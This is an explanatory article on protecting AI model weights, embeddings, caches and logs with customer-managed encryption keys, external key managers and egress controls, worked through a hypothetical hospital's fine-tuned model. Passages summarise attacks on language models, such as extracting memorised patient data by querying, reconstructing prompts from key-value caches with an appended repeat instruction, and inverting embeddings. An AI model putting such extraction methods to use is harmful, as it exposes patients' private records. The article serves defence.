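# Customer-managed encryption keys and egress controls for AI model weights and derived data

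## What has to be protected, and from whom?

Customer-managed encryption keys and egress controls are safeguards for keeping an AI model, and the data that went into it, inside boundaries an organisation has approved. A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates and governs, and that a cloud provider may use only under the customer's policy. In practice, it usually encrypts other keys, which encrypt the data. An egress control is any rule or device that limits which data may leave a network, where it may go, and how fast. The approved boundary can be a network, a set of accounts and machines, a country, or a combination of these.

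Encryption keys control who can read data, and egress controls limit where it can be sent. A thief who steals an encrypted disk bypasses every network rule but still cannot read the data. An employee whose account is allowed to decrypt patient files can read them all, and only an egress control prevents that employee from copying them to a private server. RAND, an American research organisation, lists encryption and network segmentation as separate controls for model weights and recommends both.

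### A hospital group and its model

Suppose a European hospital group wants a system to answer its doctors' and nurses' questions about patients. It downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The model has 70 billion weights in a file of about 140 gigabytes. The group fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its patient records and builds a search index over those records so that the system can look up relevant passages before it answers. Everything runs in a cloud region inside the EU, but the cloud provider is headquartered in the United States.

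The group is invented, but it closely resembles a real project. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes how a hospital team trained an open-weight model on 14,479 physician letters to draft new ones for a radiation oncology department. The team kept the work on the hospital's own infrastructure, which many hospitals cannot do. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare, recommends local or hospital-owned hosting but acknowledges that cost and infrastructure often rule it out.

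The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. In a neural network they sit on the connections between nodes, and training adjusts them until inputs mostly lead to the right outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner, for far less than it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. That gap is reason enough for an AI company to guard the weights. The hospital's base model is already public, but the hospital has to guard the change that fine-tuning made to it.

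Fine-tuned weights can contain patient data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, deliberately leaving the identifiers in. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (the American legal category for identifying medical data), comprising 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The share of outputs that repeated a run of 30 tokens from the training data rose from 2.29% with 50 tokens of input to 28.17% with 500. Some of this is boilerplate, since the same model without fine-tuning reached 7.24% at the longer length, and few outsiders start with 500 tokens of somebody's medical record. Removing names before training would still have left sensitive information in the data. When the researchers read 200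 overlapping outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that their automatic tool had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use, that fall outside the legal definition.

European regulators take the same view of the risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. France's regulator, the CNIL, treats fine-tuning on personal data as a warning sign in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026),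 and adds that restricting access to a model does not by itself make it anonymous. The hospital should assume that its fine-tuned weights are personal data until tests show otherwise.

During training, the system saves snapshots of those weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a complete, portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out. The same survey found that widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, do not define weights or checkpoints as critical data. So a hospital could pass its audits and still leave last month's checkpoints in a lightly guarded storage folder.

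The fine-tuning can also produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) used to study what models retain from medical case reports. Suppose one layer of the base model is a 4,096 × 4,096 table of numbers, *W*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two smaller tables, *B* (4,096 × 8) and *A* (8 × 4,096), and the model then computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*, and they contain everything the layer learned from the patients. Our hospital trains an adapter and then merges it into a full set of weights for serving, so it must protect both.

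The search index holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Similar texts get similar lists. The hospital cuts its records into passages and stores an embedding of each in a database. When a nurse asks a question, the system embeds the question too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest. Embeddings can reveal the original text, although engineers often assume they are private because they keep the meaning and discard the wording. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) explains that researchers showed in 2023 that a model trained to invert embeddings could recover substantial portions of the text. Adding noise does not always prevent this. In one example from *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), which used real clinical notes, two of three noise-based defences failed to hide the sensitive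 detail.

Answering a question creates still more copies. As the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from that cache. One is to append an instruction to repeat the previous content, so that the model reproduces the input from its cache. Other internal states leak as well. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports an attack that recovered almost all of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of a Llama 3 model. Logs may also keep the question, the retrieved passages and the answer in plain text, and the answer itself may quote a patient's file by design.

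Embeddings, fine-tuned weights, adapters, caches, logs and answers are derived data, meaning they are computed from sensitive data and may still reveal it. American government advice has moved towards treating them like the originals. According to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024), the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended in April 2024 that organisations encrypt "AI model weights, outputs, and logs" and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. In May 2025, the NSA and other agencies issued joint guidance that a system's outputs should get the same classification as its inputs, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

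### At rest, in transit and in use

Data is at rest when it sits on a disk, in transit when it moves between systems, and in use when a processor is working on it. Encryption ordinarily covers the first two. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) called protection for data in use "the new frontier". Data in use is ordinarily unencrypted because ordinary software cannot multiply encrypted weights by an encrypted prompt. The server has to obtain a key, decrypt the file and load the plain numbers into memory, where they stay while the model is running.

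The hospital's adapter reaches all three states within a few minutes. It is encrypted in storage and on its way to the inference server (the machine that runs the model and produces answers), but it then stays readable in that server's memory for weeks. Attoresi's *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, identifies this exposure as the gap that hardware-protected memory is supposed to close.

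### Where the hospital's data sits, and how it can leave

| What | Where the hospital keeps it | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records for training | Cloud storage; memory of the training machines | An engineer downloads it, or copies it to another account or region |
| Checkpoints | Cloud storage, often long after training ends | The same routes, with fewer people watching |
| Adapter and merged weights | Model store; disks and memory of the inference servers | A copy from the store; a read of server memory; upload inside a software package |
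| Embeddings and the passages behind them | Search database and its snapshots | A bulk export, or many small queries |
| Prompts and key-value caches | Memory of the inference servers, sometimes disk | A memory dump; a crash report sent to a vendor |
| Logs | Logging and monitoring services | Automatic forwarding to an outside monitoring company; a support ticket |
| Answers | Staff browsers and whatever staff paste them into | The permitted route out of the system; then email, a screenshot or a phone |
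| Backups of all the above | A second storage site | Replication across a border; a discarded disk |

Most of these routes exist because somebody needs them. Backups have to be stored somewhere else to be useful, and servers connect to the internet to get software updates and look up addresses, which gives an attacker a connection to hide in. The hospital can close many of these routes and narrow most of the rest, but it has to keep open the one that carries answers, because providing them is the system's purpose.

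### Six adversaries

An outside thief starts with no access. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and noted that a $180 USB cable can give full remote control of a device. Encryption at rest works well against a thief who reaches only a disk or a backup, but it does little against one who steals the password of someone with permission to decrypt.

That thief looks like an insider with legitimate permission to decrypt, such as an engineer, a contractor or a doctor with a grudge. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A key policy can reduce the number of people who may decrypt and leave a record of each time they do, but the hospital still depends on limiting what those people can take out.

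The cloud operator's staff control the physical machines that run the hospital's virtual machines. An administrator with this access, or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), may be able to read a customer's data directly from memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) treats both as threats that special hardware should block. A customer-managed key alone mainly protects stored data from them.

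Someone who controls the inference server, perhaps through a flaw in the software that serves the model, can read the decrypted weights and each new prompt. Encryption protects data on a compromised system only if that system cannot decrypt it, a condition missing from Davis Wright Tremaine's description of encryption as protecting data even when the system processing it has been compromised. The hospital has to rely on its egress controls against this attacker, at least until it adds protection for data in use.

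A government with legal power over the provider can serve an order on the company's headquarters instead of breaking in. The outcome depends largely on whether the provider can use the key without the hospital's help, and may not depend on where the data centre is.

The last adversary has an ordinary or stolen staff login and only queries the model, never touching a key or a network setting. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare models, describes the standard method, which is to generate a lot of text and look for passages to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does, since those are likely to be memorised. Rare and unique sequences are the most exposed, so in a hospital the patients most at risk are those with unusual diseases. The hospital's choice of an open-weight base slightly increases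 the risk, because the attacker can download an ideal reference model. The full method needs the target's word probabilities, though, so the attack is harder if the system returns only text.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report offers a common scale for how strong an attacker a system can withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant to stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL2 puts all keys in a key management system, while SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store and, where the technology allows, protection for weights in use.

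RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would stop a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and to protect against an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

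SL3 is a sensible minimum for the hospital, since thousands of employees will use the system and SL2 does not cover insiders. The scale fits the hospital's situation imperfectly because RAND designed it for the theft of secret frontier weights, not for embeddings or logs, and excluded the misuse of legitimate access to a model's answers. Most of RAND's analysis of states also assumes covert theft by a foreign power, so the hospital can infer little from a high level about how well its data would be protected if its provider received a lawful order to hand it over.

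## How does a customer-managed key protect stored weights and data?

The hospital's customer-managed key is stored in a key management service (KMS), which encrypts and decrypts on request. This key, called a wrapping key, encrypts only a small data key, and the data key encrypts the 140-gigabyte file of weights. This method, called envelope encryption, avoids sending the whole file to the KMS and back each time a server starts, which would be slow.

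### Envelope encryption step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes its procedure in *Generate data keys*. Here, *K* is the hospital's wrapping key, *D* is the data key and *M* is the file of weights.

1. The storage service asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS generates *D* and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted ("wrapped") under *K*.
2. The service encrypts *M* with *D*, then erases the readable *D* from memory.
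3. The service stores the wrapped *D* beside the encrypted *M*.
4. When a server needs the weights, the service sends the wrapped *D* to the KMS. The KMS checks that the caller has permission, unwraps *D* with *K* and returns it.
5. The service decrypts *M* with *D* and should again erase *D* as soon as it can.

A thief who takes the disk gets the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, but can't decrypt either without *K*, which AWS does not let anyone download. A data key is usually 256 bits long, so controlling access to 32 bytes is enough to control who can read 140 gigabytes. *K* protects every other copy the hospital stored under it in the same way, including forgotten checkpoints.

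Some AI companies change the first step. OpenAI, for example, generates the data keys itself and uses the customer's KMS only to wrap and unwrap them. According to the *EKM Technical FAQ* for its Enterprise Key Management (EKM) product, OpenAI also keeps unwrapped data keys in memory so that it doesn't have to call the KMS for every read. This makes the service faster and lets it keep working through a short KMS outage, but it also lets OpenAI go on reading data for a while after a customer withdraws permission.

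### Policies, grants and logs

Once the data is encrypted, its safety depends on who can get the KMS to unwrap a data key. The hospital sets this in a key policy, a list of permissions attached to the wrapping key. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one for its customers to copy. CMEK, in the title of Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, stands for customer-managed encryption key. The policy has three statements:

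- The customer's own AWS account has full control of the key.
- One Anthropic role may encrypt and decrypt, but only in requests that carry the customer's organisation ID.
- The same role may look up the key's description.

The policy doesn't let Anthropic change the permissions or delete the key. The organisation ID guards against mix-ups between customers. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, if a service attaches a label like this ID when it wraps a data key, the KMS will unwrap that key only if the request repeats the label exactly. If a bug at Anthropic fetched one customer's file while serving another, decryption should fail with an error instead of exposing the first customer's conversation.

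The first statement is riskier than the second because whoever administers the hospital's AWS account can rewrite the policy. An attacker who steals that administrator's login can therefore grant themselves permission to decrypt.

A key policy doesn't necessarily name everyone who can use the key. AWS also has grants, which are separate permissions for particular operations, and an auditor who reads only the policy would miss them. An authorised user can cancel a grant without changing the policy. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, uses grants when a customer imports a model under its own key. According to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*, Bedrock creates a primary grant that lasts as long as the model is in use. Bedrock uses this to create short-lived secondary grants for single operations, such as the import itself, and retires each one when the operation ends.

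The KMS can also log each use of a key, and the customer holds the log. AWS does this by default. On Google Cloud the equivalent logs are off by default, according to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*.

The log records requests for keys, which are much rarer than reads of data. OpenAI tells customers to expect far fewer KMS requests than user messages, with occasional spikes when cached keys expire. According to a 2026 post on the AWS Security Blog, an encrypted disk attached to a running server can produce no KMS activity for months or years. The hospital can therefore learn from the log when a service obtained a data key, but not how many patients' files the service then read.

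### Who can decrypt under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Where the wrapping key is | Who can decrypt the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned key | The provider's KMS, under the provider's rules | The provider's services, without asking the customer |
| Customer-managed key | A KMS, under the customer's policy | Anyone the policy or a grant admits, usually including the provider's service |
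| Imported key | The same, plus the customer's own copy | The same parties |
| Encryption by the client before upload | Wherever the customer chooses | Whoever the customer allows to unwrap the data key, possibly nobody at the provider |

Provider-owned keys are the usual default. They protect against a stolen disk about as well as a customer-managed key does, because the cipher is the same. But customers can't inspect an AWS-owned key, audit its use or, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*, disable it. They can do all three with a customer-managed key.

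The provider can still decrypt data protected by a customer-managed key. In Amazon Bedrock, the customer's key adds a second layer of encryption over AWS's own, and the service can decrypt both layers while its grant to use the key lasts. OpenAI's customers get somewhat more separation, because OpenAI stores the encrypted data while the wrapping key sits in the customer's account at a cloud provider. Someone who copies OpenAI's disks would still need access to that cloud provider's key management service (KMS) to decrypt the data, but someone who takes over OpenAI's live service inherits its permission to use the KMS.

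With an imported key, the customer generates the key material and uploads a copy to the KMS. This doesn't change who can decrypt, but it gives the customer more control over how long the key is usable. The customer can disable the key by deleting the uploaded copy or letting it expire on a set date, and can upload the material again later. This arrangement is usually called "bring your own key", but OpenAI uses that phrase for any wrapping key in the customer's own cloud account, so a buyer should ask which arrangement a product offers. Another option, an external key manager, keeps the wrapping key outside the cloud provider's systems, which matters mainly when a government might compel the provider to give it access.

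Client-side encryption can prevent the provider from reading the hospital's files at all. The hospital encrypts them before uploading, using a library such as those AWS recommends, and never gives the provider permission to unwrap the data keys. This works well for backups, but not for a model that the provider has to train or run, because the provider can't compute with the encrypted files.

Some products encrypt data on the customer's machines but still let the provider decrypt it. Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes open-weight models for customers, has upload tools that encrypt training data before it leaves the customer's machines. Fireworks can then ask the customer's KMS to unwrap the data key, and it processes the data unencrypted in memory during training. Encrypting before upload protects the data in transit, but who can read it still depends on who has permission to unwrap the key.

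### What AI services encrypt under the customer's key

A service can truthfully advertise customer-managed keys without using them to encrypt the fine-tuned model. Fireworks AI encrypts a fine-tuning job's datasets and intermediate checkpoints with the customer's key, but lists encryption of the final weights as "coming soon". It supports LoRA, the method our hospital uses, so the hospital could train its adapter there. The hospital's key would protect the last checkpoint, but not the nearly identical finished adapter or the prompts and answers once the model was in use.

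Bedrock is a better fit for the weights, since its customer key covers imported open-weight models such as Llama. Google Cloud's *CMEK* has the widest list. On Google's AI platform, the customer's key can cover:

- uploaded model files and evaluation results
- the copies of model files that a deployed model uses
- feature stores, which hold the processed inputs to a model
- the data files behind vector search indexes, where the hospital's embeddings would be

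Google's managed tuning is more limited because the customer's key works with the tuning pipelines for only three kinds of model, and Llama isn't one of them. The hospital could instead run its own training job and have its key cover the code, the data and any temporary files on disk. Job and dataset names stay under Google's key, so staff shouldn't put a patient's name in one.

On the older, hub-based version of Microsoft's Foundry platform, a customer can choose its own key only when it creates the hub. Microsoft also requires a separate setting for each underlying service, including the storage account that holds uploaded files. Each customer gets a dedicated instance of the search service. Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, encrypts training data and fine-tuned models, but it uses Microsoft's keys by default, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption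 of data at rest*.

OpenAI's own EKM covers "application state", the data that its services store to carry out a task. This appears to include fine-tuned models, because OpenAI warns that customers who revoke a key can't use their earlier ones. EKM doesn't work with the Assistants interface or fine-tuning on images, and OpenAI returns an error if a customer tries to use either. This is better than how Google handles some of its conversational services, which can store a session for up to seven days. If the customer hasn't set up a "serving profile" that links these services to the customer's key, Google encrypts the session with Google's own key and the request still succeeds.

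Anthropic's product protects conversations and files, not customers' weights. In its June 2026 version, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* put message content, attached files, tool settings and backups under the customer's key. It left out:

- caches and other data that is not at rest
- anything with a lifetime shorter than 24 hours
- audit logs and telemetry (automatic reports on how the system is running)
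- Workbench, a tool in the company's console

Customers may need audit logs for compliance after they revoke the key, which is a good reason to exclude the logs from the key's coverage. Excluding caches is harder to justify because researchers have reconstructed users' prompts from key-value caches, although a lifetime of under a day limits the damage. OpenAI may keep encrypted prompt caches on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours and classes them as application state, so on a literal reading the customer's key covers them.

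OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs are a separate category from application state. They can contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. A hospital should get written confirmation of which key protects them. Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that customers would be able to keep the activity data used for misuse monitoring in their own cloud storage, under their own keys.

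According to the current version of Anthropic's documentation, a customer-managed key still protects only data written after the key takes effect. If a hospital used Claude for a year before adding its key, that year's conversations would remain under Anthropic's key. The hospital should therefore set up its key before the first upload. It should also test the key in a separate workspace, because it can't remove or replace the key later.

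### Rotation, revocation and destruction

Rotating a wrapping key means generating new key material under the same name. The KMS wraps new data keys with the new material and keeps the old material so that it can still unwrap existing data keys. OpenAI, Microsoft and Fireworks AI don't re-encrypt existing data after a rotation. Rotation therefore limits how much data depends on any one version of the key, but it doesn't protect data whose data key has already leaked. If a contractor copied an encrypted file last week along with its unwrapped data key, he can still read the file after the hospital rotates its wrapping key. Re-encrypting the weights with a new data key would protect only the hospital's copy.

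How much data a stolen data key exposes depends on how often the service replaces the key. The OpenAI FAQ contradicts itself about this interval. According to one answer, the service creates a new data key every 24 hours and checks the customer's KMS every hour. According to a later answer, it creates a new key about every 60 minutes, so a stolen key would expose only one hour of data. The discrepancy may come from confusing key replacement with key rechecking. Until OpenAI clarifies this, it is safer to assume that one data key protects a full day's data.

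A customer can revoke the provider's use of a key by disabling the key, changing its policy or cancelling a grant. Destroying a key is permanent, so AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting it, during which the customer can cancel. If the customer imported the key material, deleting that material makes the key unusable almost immediately, but a customer who kept a copy can still recover the data.

Providers make revoking a key sound more final than it needs to be. OpenAI tells customers that they can't recover a workspace by attaching a new key and will have to start another one. This is because a different wrapping key can't unwrap the old data keys. Re-enabling the original key, however, can restore access. Fireworks AI states that access resumes when the customer restores the key, and AWS gives the same advice for encrypted disks. Anthropic's June documentation described even a disabled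 key as a permanent loss, while the current version reserves that warning for deletion. A hospital that needs to act quickly should disable the key first and leave deletion for later.

The hospital should also check that it can disable the key. The AWS blog post offers a policy statement that prevents anyone from deleting a key used in the past 365 days, which is a sensible guard against accidents. But the same statement also prevents anyone from disabling the key. A hospital that copied it unchanged couldn't disable the key during an incident until somebody edited the policy.

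### The hospital revokes its key

Suppose the hospital runs its own servers on AWS and has a training job at Fireworks AI and a project at OpenAI, each under a separate key. At 09:00 on a Monday, it learns that a contractor's account has been copying files from its model store, and it disables all three keys at once.

| Time | What stops | What stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Within seconds, the KMS refuses new requests. Nobody can open a stored checkpoint or attach an encrypted disk. | Everything that a running server or service has already unlocked |
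| About 09:05 | Fireworks AI's cached data keys expire and the training job fails. | The OpenAI project and the hospital's own servers |
| About 10:00 | OpenAI's cached data keys expire. Earlier fine-tuned models, batch files and stored responses become unusable. | The hospital's own servers |
| When the hospital shuts its servers down | The memory loses the weights, and the disks won't attach again. | Copies that never depended on the keys |
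| 7 to 30 days after a deletion request | AWS destroys the hospital's wrapping key, and every copy that depended on it is lost. | The same outside copies |

The hospital's own inference server is the last to stop working after the wrapping key is disabled. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains why with the example of an encrypted disk. When a server attaches the disk, AWS unwraps the data key once and holds it in dedicated hardware until the server detaches the disk, so disabling the wrapping key has no immediate effect on the server or the disk. Disabling it affects weights already in the server's memory even less, because the server no longer needs any key to use them. Nurses and any intruder on the server could keep getting answers all week.

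Cloud AI platforms differ in whether disabling the key also stops a deployed model. Google takes the model out of service automatically. On Microsoft's hub-based platform, revocation stops new fine-tuning and downloads, but existing deployments keep serving requests until somebody deletes them. AWS promises that Bedrock won't be able to access the imported model, but gives no deadline for copies it has already loaded. The hospital should record for each service whether disabling the key stops the model. Where it doesn't, the hospital should disable the key before shutting down the servers, because an automatic restart while the key still works could fetch the data key again and reload the weights.

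An hour's delay compares well with other cloud software. Adobe allows up to 24 hours for a revocation to reach the main data stores of its Experience Platform, which holds companies' customer data. An hour is still enough time to copy 140 gigabytes over a fast connection. Cancelling a grant usually takes effect within a few seconds, but AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants* warns that it can take several minutes.

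Some copies stay readable whatever the hospital does with its key. The contractor had permission to read the store, so the storage service decrypted each file before sending it to him, and the weights on his laptop are unencrypted. The key also doesn't protect log entries already forwarded to an outside monitoring company or answers that staff pasted into emails. A backup at the second site stays readable if somebody encrypted it under a different key, which is common when a copy crosses regions or accounts.

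The providers' own documentation is the source for all these delays, and a customer can check only part of it. OpenAI encourages customers to rehearse revocation in a sandbox and offers a command that immediately confirms whether OpenAI can still use the key. A rehearsal will show that the customer has lost access, but not that the provider has erased every data key from every machine's memory. The hospital has to rely on contracts and outside audits for that.

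### Is the cipher the weak point?

An attacker will do much better by stealing a login than by trying to break the encryption. The data is usually encrypted using AES with a 256-bit key. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. On a quantum computer, the best known general method, Grover's algorithm, would cut the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible.

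The wrapping key may be weaker than the data key. Anthropic's set-up guides for AWS and Google Cloud call for a symmetric wrapping key, which means the same secret wraps and unwraps the data key. On Microsoft's Azure, both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for an RSA key, and Microsoft's hub-based platform accepts only 2,048-bit RSA keys. RSA wraps with a public key and unwraps with a private key, and its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could factor that number efficiently using Shor's algorithm, recover the 32-byte data key and decrypt the file, however strong the file's own cipher is.

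Envelope encryption makes this easier to exploit because the wrapped data key is stored beside the data. A thief can copy both today, along with the public key, which isn't secret, and wait for a quantum computer that can unwrap the key. Model weights may be obsolete by then, but a patient's psychiatric history will still be sensitive, so the hospital has more reason to worry than most AI companies do. It should choose an AES wrapping key where the service allows one. OpenAI, for instance, uses AES-256 keys with Oracle's cloud. The hospital should also ask how the KMS sends unwrapped data keys to the service, since many encrypted connections still establish session keys using methods that Shor's algorithm would break.

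The standard replacements for RSA rely largely on lattice problems, which belong to a different branch of mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on these problems by an internal Claude model, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Three support the security of some lattice systems, but the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that this attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST,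 which issues the standards, affirmed its confidence in them on 3 December in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026). AES doesn't depend on lattices, so the results don't affect data keys or AES wrapping keys. The concern about RSA is more pressing, because in the same week American officials urged a faster switch, citing separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026), although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

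## Does holding the key in one country keep the data under that country's control?

A key held in Europe keeps data under European control only while the data stays encrypted and no company that must obey another government can use the key. Our hospital doesn't fully meet either condition. Its records and model weights are stored in an EU region of an American cloud, encrypted with a key that the cloud's own services are allowed to use. Its inference server also has to decrypt the weights before it can answer queries.

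Sales material for cloud services often runs four separate facts together under words like "residency" and "sovereignty":

- where the stored data is
- where a machine processes it
- where the wrapping key is
- whose law binds the companies that can use the key

A provider can commit to storing data in a region without committing to process it there. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can have their content "stored at rest" in a chosen region, such as Europe, according to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). That commitment doesn't cover where their conversations are processed. For software that calls its models directly, OpenAI also processes the requests in the chosen region.

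The location of the disks can be a poor guide to how exposed the data is to a foreign court. Suppose the hospital encrypts a backup on its own machines, keeps the only key in Munich and sends the backup to a data centre in Virginia. An American court could order the provider to hand over the backup, but the file would be unreadable. The live copy in Frankfurt is more exposed to the same court because the provider's services can decrypt it.

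### How an external key manager works

An external key manager moves the wrapping key out of the provider's hands. The hospital could run one on a hardware security module in its own basement or pay a European company to run it. In the arrangement that AWS's *External key stores* describes, opening a file of weights takes five steps:

1. The storage service sends the wrapped data key to AWS's KMS.
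2. The KMS forwards it, with the ID of the external key, to a proxy (a go-between program) that the hospital runs. The KMS signs the request so that the proxy knows who sent it.
3. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules the hospital has added and passes the request to the key manager.
4. The key manager removes its layer of encryption and sends back the result, which is still encrypted under a second key that only AWS holds.
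5. The KMS removes that second layer and gives the readable data key to the storage service, which decrypts the weights.

The hospital's key manager receives a small encrypted package and the name of the key to use on it, but never the weights, the patient records or the readable data key. Under AWS's specification for the proxy, the KMS can also pass along who made the request and through which service, so the hospital can refuse requests that don't come from its model store.

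AWS has access to the unencrypted data key, because its KMS generates the key and recovers it each time the hospital's key manager approves a request. The hospital can refuse any new decryption, but AWS's machines can still read whatever the hospital allows them to decrypt.

The double encryption also makes the hospital dependent on AWS, since neither can decrypt the files alone. Before leaving AWS, the hospital has to decrypt its files there.

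Refusing further use of a key can't undo a decryption that has already happened. According to AWS, disconnecting an external key store has the same delayed effect as disabling an ordinary customer-managed key. If the hospital disconnected its key store one minute after an American order arrived, nobody could open last month's checkpoints, but data already decrypted on the running inference server would stay exposed.

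The providers themselves don't recommend external keys to most customers. AWS warns that the risk of outages and delays will usually exceed the "perceived security benefits". Microsoft offered an equivalent later. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, customers have to ask their account team for access, and the product covers only data at rest. Microsoft says it is for meeting specific regulatory constraints, "not increasing baseline security". Both companies have an interest in keeping keys on their own platforms, but the warning is fair, because a hospital that keeps its keys in its basement could be unable to restart its clinical system if the basement loses power.

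### A stated reason for each decryption

A key manager that sees only an encrypted package has little basis for approving or refusing a request. Google's Key Access Justifications attach a reason code to each request for an enrolled key, and the customer sets a policy on which reasons to accept. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists the reasons, and the right-hand column below gives possible responses for a cautious hospital.

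| Reason | When Google gives it | The hospital's response |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated access | The hospital's own account asks for its data | Allow |
| Modified customer-initiated access | The same, but in the past week a Google administrator reset the organisation's root account or Google made an emergency access nearby | Refuse until somebody has checked |
| Google-initiated system operation | Automatic indexing, caching or backup | Allow, or services may fail |
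| Third-party data request | Google is responding to legal process | Refuse |
| Customer-authorised workflow servicing | A technical fault prevented a more precise reason | Google recommends allowing it |
| Reason unspecified | An error, a bug or "some other circumstance" | Refuse, and accept some outages |

The second row covers an obvious way round the system, in which Google takes over a customer's account and requests data as the customer. The fifth row is more awkward because requests with that code can come from the hospital's own staff, an automated system or Google's support engineers, and the hospital can't tell which. If the hospital follows Google's advice, it accepts some access by Google staff without a specific reason, but if it doesn't, a fault at Google could stop its services.

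Google's own KMS normally enforces the policy, but Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* describes a version, available to some customers of Google's sovereign packages, that only an outside key manager enforces. This version protects better against a government order because Google can't switch the policy off. The hospital would still have to trust the reasons, because Google's systems generate them and the cryptography doesn't prove they are true.

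A hospital would also have to change the default settings. An older version of *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, a manual from the French security company Thales, describes a default policy for new connections to Google that allows every client and every supported reason for access. A hospital that left this default in place would have approved legal requests in advance.

Google Cloud applies the feature only when data moves from at rest to in use, and exempts some virtual machine and disk features. Once a server has loaded patient records for a valid reason, such as answering a nurse, reading them from memory doesn't require another key request, so no new reason is needed.

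### What American law can demand

European customers worry about one sentence that the CLOUD Act added to Title 18 of the U.S. Code in 2018. It requires a provider of communication or remote computing services to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

The sentence gives investigators no general right to browse, and they still need the legal process that the rest of the chapter prescribes. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents of communications that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. But a court can also forbid the provider to tell its customer. The hospital may then not know that there is anything to refuse, and an unexpected entry in its key manager's log could be the only sign.

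Under this sentence, the server's location is irrelevant, so the outcome depends on whether the provider has "control" of the data. A provider whose services can call its own KMS plainly controls the readable data. With an external key manager, the provider controls the encrypted file, but it is much less clear whether it also "controls" a readable version that it could get only with the hospital's help. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt. The hospital is therefore in the strongest position when the provider has only ciphertext at the time the order arrives, as with the backup in Virginia.

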